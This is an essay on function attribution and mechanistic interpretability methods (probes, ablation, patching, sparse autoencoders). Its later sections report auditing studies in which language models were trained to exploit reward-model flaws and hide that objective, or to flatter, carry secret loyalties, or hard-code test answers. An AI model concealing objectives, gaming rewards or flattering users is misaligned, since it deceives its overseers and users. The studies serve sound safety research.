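*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes an account of functions that doesn't depend on causal history (the "etiological" part). On this proposal, an AI system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A part of the system has the function of doing *F* if doing *F* contributes to what the system is for, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking.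 The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would last, so by this definition forming plates was a function of the minerals.

The example answers Hurshman (2024). According to the abstract, Hurshman denies that parts of opaque networks get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about the parts. The proposal combines intentions for the whole system with Cummins's causal roles for its parts. Unlike Cummins's account, it allows a part to malfunction, because the system is supposed to achieve something. The abstract also argues that the proposal suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know how a model does its present job and why it might fail.

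In CoinRun, however, this proposal gives a slightly strange result. The agent's deployment function is to get coins, and whatever part makes it run right helps it do so in the training levels. When the coin is elsewhere, the same part still makes the agent run right. The agent fails, but it is hard to say the part has malfunctioned. Deployment functions also vary with the user. If a charity uses a model to answer questions about leases and a propagandist uses it to write false news, the same part could have a function for the charity and none for the propagandist.

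The proposal can't explain why a network has parts that serve nobody's purpose. Suppose a chat assistant flatters people because raters tended to prefer flattering answers. The developer didn't want flattery and users may dislike it, so whatever produces it has no deployment function, though its training history explains why it is there.

### Whose purpose the explanation names

"The agent runs right in order to get the coin" is true if it means that the designers wanted an agent that gets coins. It is also defensible as a claim about training, since running right led to coins, which earned points. It is false as a prediction, because the agent will run past a coin in the middle of the level. Anyone who explains a trained network by its purpose needs to say which of these claims they mean, because each requires different evidence.

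Explanations of a whole network usually name the purpose its designers or users have for it, and what those people say and do is good evidence of that purpose. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* relies on designers' purposes even to explain the meaning of a chatbot's answers. It says the answers can be true or false because the programmers designed the system to produce true sentences. Ruyant also gives the makers a central role in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers constructed, rather than the world directly.

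Selection can explain a behavior that nobody intended. Training strengthened the assistant's flattery because it raised the ratings, but the raters may not have noticed that they were rewarding it, and the training program had no aims of its own. This history also does not show that the assistant wants to please people. Even the claim that training strengthened flattery because of its effect on the ratings requires evidence that separates flattery from other qualities the raters might have rewarded, such as flattering answers that were no more accurate or helpful than plain ones but still got higher ratings.

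Training may sometimes reward an effect that people have no words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. A part of such a model could then have a selected function that its designers did not intend and cannot yet describe.

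## How claims about what a network or its parts do are tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what parts of a network do in two ways, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers divide the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a role, such as registering whether a film review is favourable, and then look for a part that fills it.

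Reverse engineering can reveal things nobody would have thought to look for. One small network learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, by combining waves of different frequencies, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Looking for a part with a named role is easier, but it can only find concepts that researchers have already thought of and can define well enough to label examples.

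### Probing, ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders

Suppose a language model continues "I loved that film, it was" with "great" and "I hated that film, it was" with "terrible". Let its score be how much more strongly it favours "great" than "terrible". In a toy version of the model, the score is the sum of the outputs of parts A and B. A third part, C, also produces an output, but nothing else in the model uses it.

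| Part | Output for "loved" | Output for "hated" | Can a probe tell the sentences apart? | Score for "loved" with the part zeroed | Score for "loved" with the part patched from "hated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −3 | Yes | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | No | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −1 | Yes | 4 | 4 |

If nobody interferes, the score is 3 + 1 = 4 for "loved" and −3 + 1 = −2 for "hated".

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's internal numbers. For example, researchers label some texts as favourable or unfavourable, run the network on them and record the outputs of one part. They then train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each recorded number by a weight, add up the results and classify the text as favourable if the total is high enough. The test on fresh texts is essential because,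 with 1,000 numbers per text and only 100 texts, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels it is trained on, even if they are random.

*Ablation* means replacing a part's output with something uninformative and letting the rest of the network run. Zeroing A lowers the score for "loved" from 4 to 1, and zeroing B lowers it to 3. Researchers can also substitute the part's average output. A's average over the two sentences is 0, so the result is the same as zeroing it. B's average is 1, which is what B already produces, so substituting the average makes B look irrelevant.

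In *activation patching*, researchers save a part's output from a run on one text and insert it into a run on another. Copying A's output from the "hated" run into the "loved" run changes the score from 4 to −2, so the model now favours "terrible". Patching tests only what differs between the two texts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" can show which parts carry information about the country, but not which parts carry the information that the answer should be a city.

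These three methods need a list of parts to work on, and the obvious candidates are often unsuitable. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these patterns:

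1. Researchers run the original network on many texts and record the outputs of one layer as a list of numbers, **h**.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn **h** into a much longer list, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, in which nearly every number is zero, and to rebuild **h** from that list. Each *f*ᵢ is the strength of one *feature*, and each feature has a fixed pattern **d**ᵢ. The rebuilt version is **ĥ** = Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ, and a common training objective is to make |**h** − **ĥ**|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ as small as possible, where *λ* sets how heavily training penalises active features.
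3. They look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what these have in common. Language models now often do the guessing.

Guesses about what a pattern means can be wrong. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, people interpreted the same pattern in a language model very differently depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Rebuilding a layer from features is also imperfect. When researchers put a rebuilt layer with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

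*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that observe a network, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, from methods that intervene in it, such as ablation and patching. The toy model shows why both are useful. A probe finds the reviewer's opinion in C as easily as in A, and only an intervention reveals that C makes no difference.

### Information that is present and information that is used

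Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that researchers slide too easily from one kind of claim to another. Their principles separate the following claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- Some information is present in a part.
- The network uses that information.
- The part matters to the behaviour.
- The part has a particular role.
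- The roles of several parts fit together in a particular way.

A successful probe is good evidence that a network contains the information. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the information and check that later parts of the network, or its output, change as expected. Patching A produces the expected change, but patching C does not. Something like C occurs in practice. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that language models encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. They report a similar result for human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity in many areas of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

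Researchers usually test whether a part matters by ablating it, but the result depends on how they do the ablation, as B shows. Ablation can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training. If the output then becomes nonsense, the cause may be the unusual state rather than the loss of what the part normally contributes.

### A backup that hides a contribution

An ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. Suppose the toy model has a backup that produces nothing while A is working but produces 2 for "loved" when A's output is zero.

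| Switched off | Score for "loved" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| A | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| The backup | 4 | 0 |
| A and the backup | 1 | 3 |

A contributes 3 units to the output, but removing it lowers the output by only 1. The direct effect of removing A is −3, the indirect effect through the backup is +2, and ablation measures the sum. A researcher who ablated one part at a time would conclude that A matters a little and that the backup doesn't matter. She could discover her mistake by ablating both, by measuring how other parts change when A is removed, or by holding the backup at its usual value of 0 while she removes A.

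Hu and colleagues report that when researchers ablate a language model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, later parts of the model make up for some of the loss. How much they make up varies from one input to another. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A supplied 3 of the 4 units in the normal run, which is what someone needs to know to understand how the model produced this score. Without A, the score would still have been 3, which is what someone thinking of deleting A needs to know. Similarly, the first of two rocks thrown at a bottle can break it even if the second would have broken it anyway.

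Interventions can exaggerate a part's contribution too. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops them from singing properly. This can make the region seem necessary for song, although birds recover their singing after losing the region permanently. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing the region disrupts circuits further along, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

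### What lesioning a microprocessor seemed to show

We can know that A matters without knowing what it does. It might register the reviewer's opinion, or it might just respond to the word "loved". We can test this with the text "I never loved that film, it was". A's output should be negative if it registers opinion, but should stay at 3 if it responds to the word. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a part performs, then work out what should and shouldn't change if they are right.

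In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) showed what can happen without such hypotheses. Neuroscientists can rarely check their conclusions about the brain against a known answer, so the pair applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated every transistor in the 6502, a processor used in early home computers and games consoles, and treated the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours.

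They then disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling some of the rest stopped only one. Someone who reasoned as people often do about brain lesions would conclude that the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong were "Donkey Kong transistors".

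The processor has no transistor dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 in a certain kind of addition, and only *Donkey Kong*, of the three games tested, needs that addition to start up. Disabling the transistor stops *Donkey Kong* and doesn't affect the other two games, but a fourth game might need the same addition. The lesion correctly shows that *Donkey Kong* depends on the transistor, but doesn't show that the transistor has a function specific to that game.

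Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although these transistors had no direct part in setting it. Researchers using a probe on a neural network could likewise mistake a correlation for evidence of what a part does.

Jonas and Kording's study gives strong reason not to name a part after the task that fails without it. It's less informative about patching or carefully chosen interventions, which they didn't try. Claims about a network's parts are also harder to test than claims about a chip's, because a network has no equivalent of the chip's blueprint, which can settle what an adder is.

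### How roles fit together

Even when researchers have a plausible role for each part, they still need to know how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that have to wait before making a movement. While a mouse waits, activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the plan by itself, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. So either side can maintain the plan, and a working side can restore the other. Silencing only one side could not have shown whether it recovered by itself or because of the other side.

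In neural networks, the corresponding claims are usually about circuits. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, and several circuits may reproduce the same outputs. Sharkey and colleagues add that a circuit can match the network well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs, which is easy to miss if one reports only the average. For example, if the network gives a score of 4 on each of two inputs and the circuit gives 6 and 2, their averages are equal even though each of the circuit's scores is off by 2.

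### No unique list of parts

Claims about roles and circuits depend on how researchers have divided the network into parts. The features that sparse autoencoders find depend on choices that have little to do with the network, although people once hoped that this method would find the network's natural parts.

Autoencoders can learn features that the network itself does not use, partly because of their training objective. Suppose a layer represents "red" by the pattern (1, 0) and "square" by (0, 1), so that a red square produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two features needs a strength of 1 for each, and its penalty, *λ* times the sum of the strengths, is 2*λ*. If it has room for a third feature of the same length, (1, 1)/√2, it can rebuild the red square from that feature alone with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours a separate "red square"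 feature, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. With more room, the autoencoder may also add features for blue squares and red circles.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss a related problem called feature splitting, in which researchers get many fine-grained features or fewer, coarser ones, depending on the settings they choose. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts have one. The random starting weights also affect the result. According to Hu and colleagues, independently trained autoencoders can produce different individual features, although each full set covers much the same patterns.

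Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and researchers who want to control a network may need different parts from those who want to detect deception. This fits Cummins's account, on which a part has a causal-role function only relative to an analysis. Their argument is a good defence of having both a coarse list and a fine one. It is less convincing when differences come from random starting weights, because two researchers with the same purpose, method and data can still get different features. If they do, a claim about what one feature does needs support from an intervention or from finding a similar feature in other runs.

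### A language model with a hidden objective

Another way to test these methods is to plant something in a network and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on documents written for the experiment, which described flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. According to the documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

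Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. The teams tested its behaviour, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active. Only the fourth team failed to find the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data. That is plausible, but the fourth team also lacked the weights, so its failure can't show which of the two it needed more.

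AI systems can play the same game many times, which gives better statistics. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an AI investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another program pooled the findings of many investigators. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data mattered most. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so the investigator's success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

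Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model that anyone can study. Questioning it almost never exposed the objective. But one autoencoder feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all supposed flaws of reward models. The feature was also active on the documents that described these flaws. This suggests that the model had learned to group these unrelated habits together, which would be hard to guess from its answers. In the original model, though, the feature had responded mostly to technical and scientific text, so its earlier label would have been little help. The evidence also shows only when the feature is active. Showing that it drives the habits would require changing the feature and checking whether the habits change.

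### Later tests in 2026

Studies from 2026 are less encouraging about sparse autoencoders. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to one country, in 56 models and gave an AI investigator various tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second language model write many text openings for the tested model to continue, which didn't require looking inside the tested model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped with one model that was biased against AI regulation, raising the investigator's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, but it succeeded 15 times with either of two tools that used only the model's text.

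The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model tended to write programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Better investigators might therefore learn more from the same tools.

How researchers plant a behaviour may also make it unusually easy or hard to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food. They used seven training methods and matched how strongly models with the same quirk showed it, but interpretability tools' ability to detect the quirk still varied greatly with the method. Quirks worked into the model's original training were often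 harder to detect than ones added afterwards. This matters because a real unwanted behaviour would probably develop during ordinary training, as a chat assistant's flattery does.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided the problem by studying behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a model had to explain a short piece of code in which `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a whole number from 2 to 11. The names of the two inputs, "max" and "min", misled the model into describing the range wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts.

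Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the results of such experiments. An AI predictor read the conversation and judged whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, with or without one of three tools that read the model's internal numbers. None of the tools, which included sparse autoencoders, improved its predictions.

Hu and colleagues' distinctions help explain this result. The tools usually reported both what the researchers had changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between them. One tool, which describes internal states in ordinary language, explicitly identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where there was an effect. The predictor learned what information was present but had to guess what the model did with it. Karvonen and colleagues excluded ablation and patching because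 a predictor that could intervene might simply run the experiment instead of predicting the result. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on observation alone, but it doesn't show how much interventions would help.

### Causal roles and proper functions

Together, these methods can establish that a part has a causal role. The best examples are small, such as the few connections that closed quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model. Any result holds for the inputs researchers tested, the way they intervened and the list of parts they started with.

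A proper function is harder to establish, because experiments on a finished network show what a part does, not what it is supposed to do. The backup in the toy model clearly has the causal role of keeping the score up when A fails. But if A never failed during training, replacing A can't be the reason training kept the backup. The backup may be left over from an earlier stage, or training may have kept it because it helped on other texts where A's output is close to zero. Some training methods switch off parts at random, and a network trained that way could have backups that training kept because they replaced the missing parts. Ablation alone would not reveal which kind of backup a network had.

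In the hidden-objective experiment, the teams wanted to know what the model had been trained to do, and the training data were direct evidence of that. The model's internal features also helped, partly by suggesting what to look for in the data. Jonas and Kording knew from the engineers' design of the chip that a transistor belonged to an adder. They could not have learned this from seeing which games stopped when it was disabled.

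Experiments on the finished network can still be good evidence of a proper function, as Harvey's work on the heart was, even if they aren't enough to establish one. If ablating a part makes the network worse at predicting the kind of text it was trained on, that is a reason to think training kept the part for what it contributes there. Researchers who have saved versions of the network from different stages of training can also check whether the part appeared when those predictions improved. They can then train the network again without film reviews to see whether anything like A develops.
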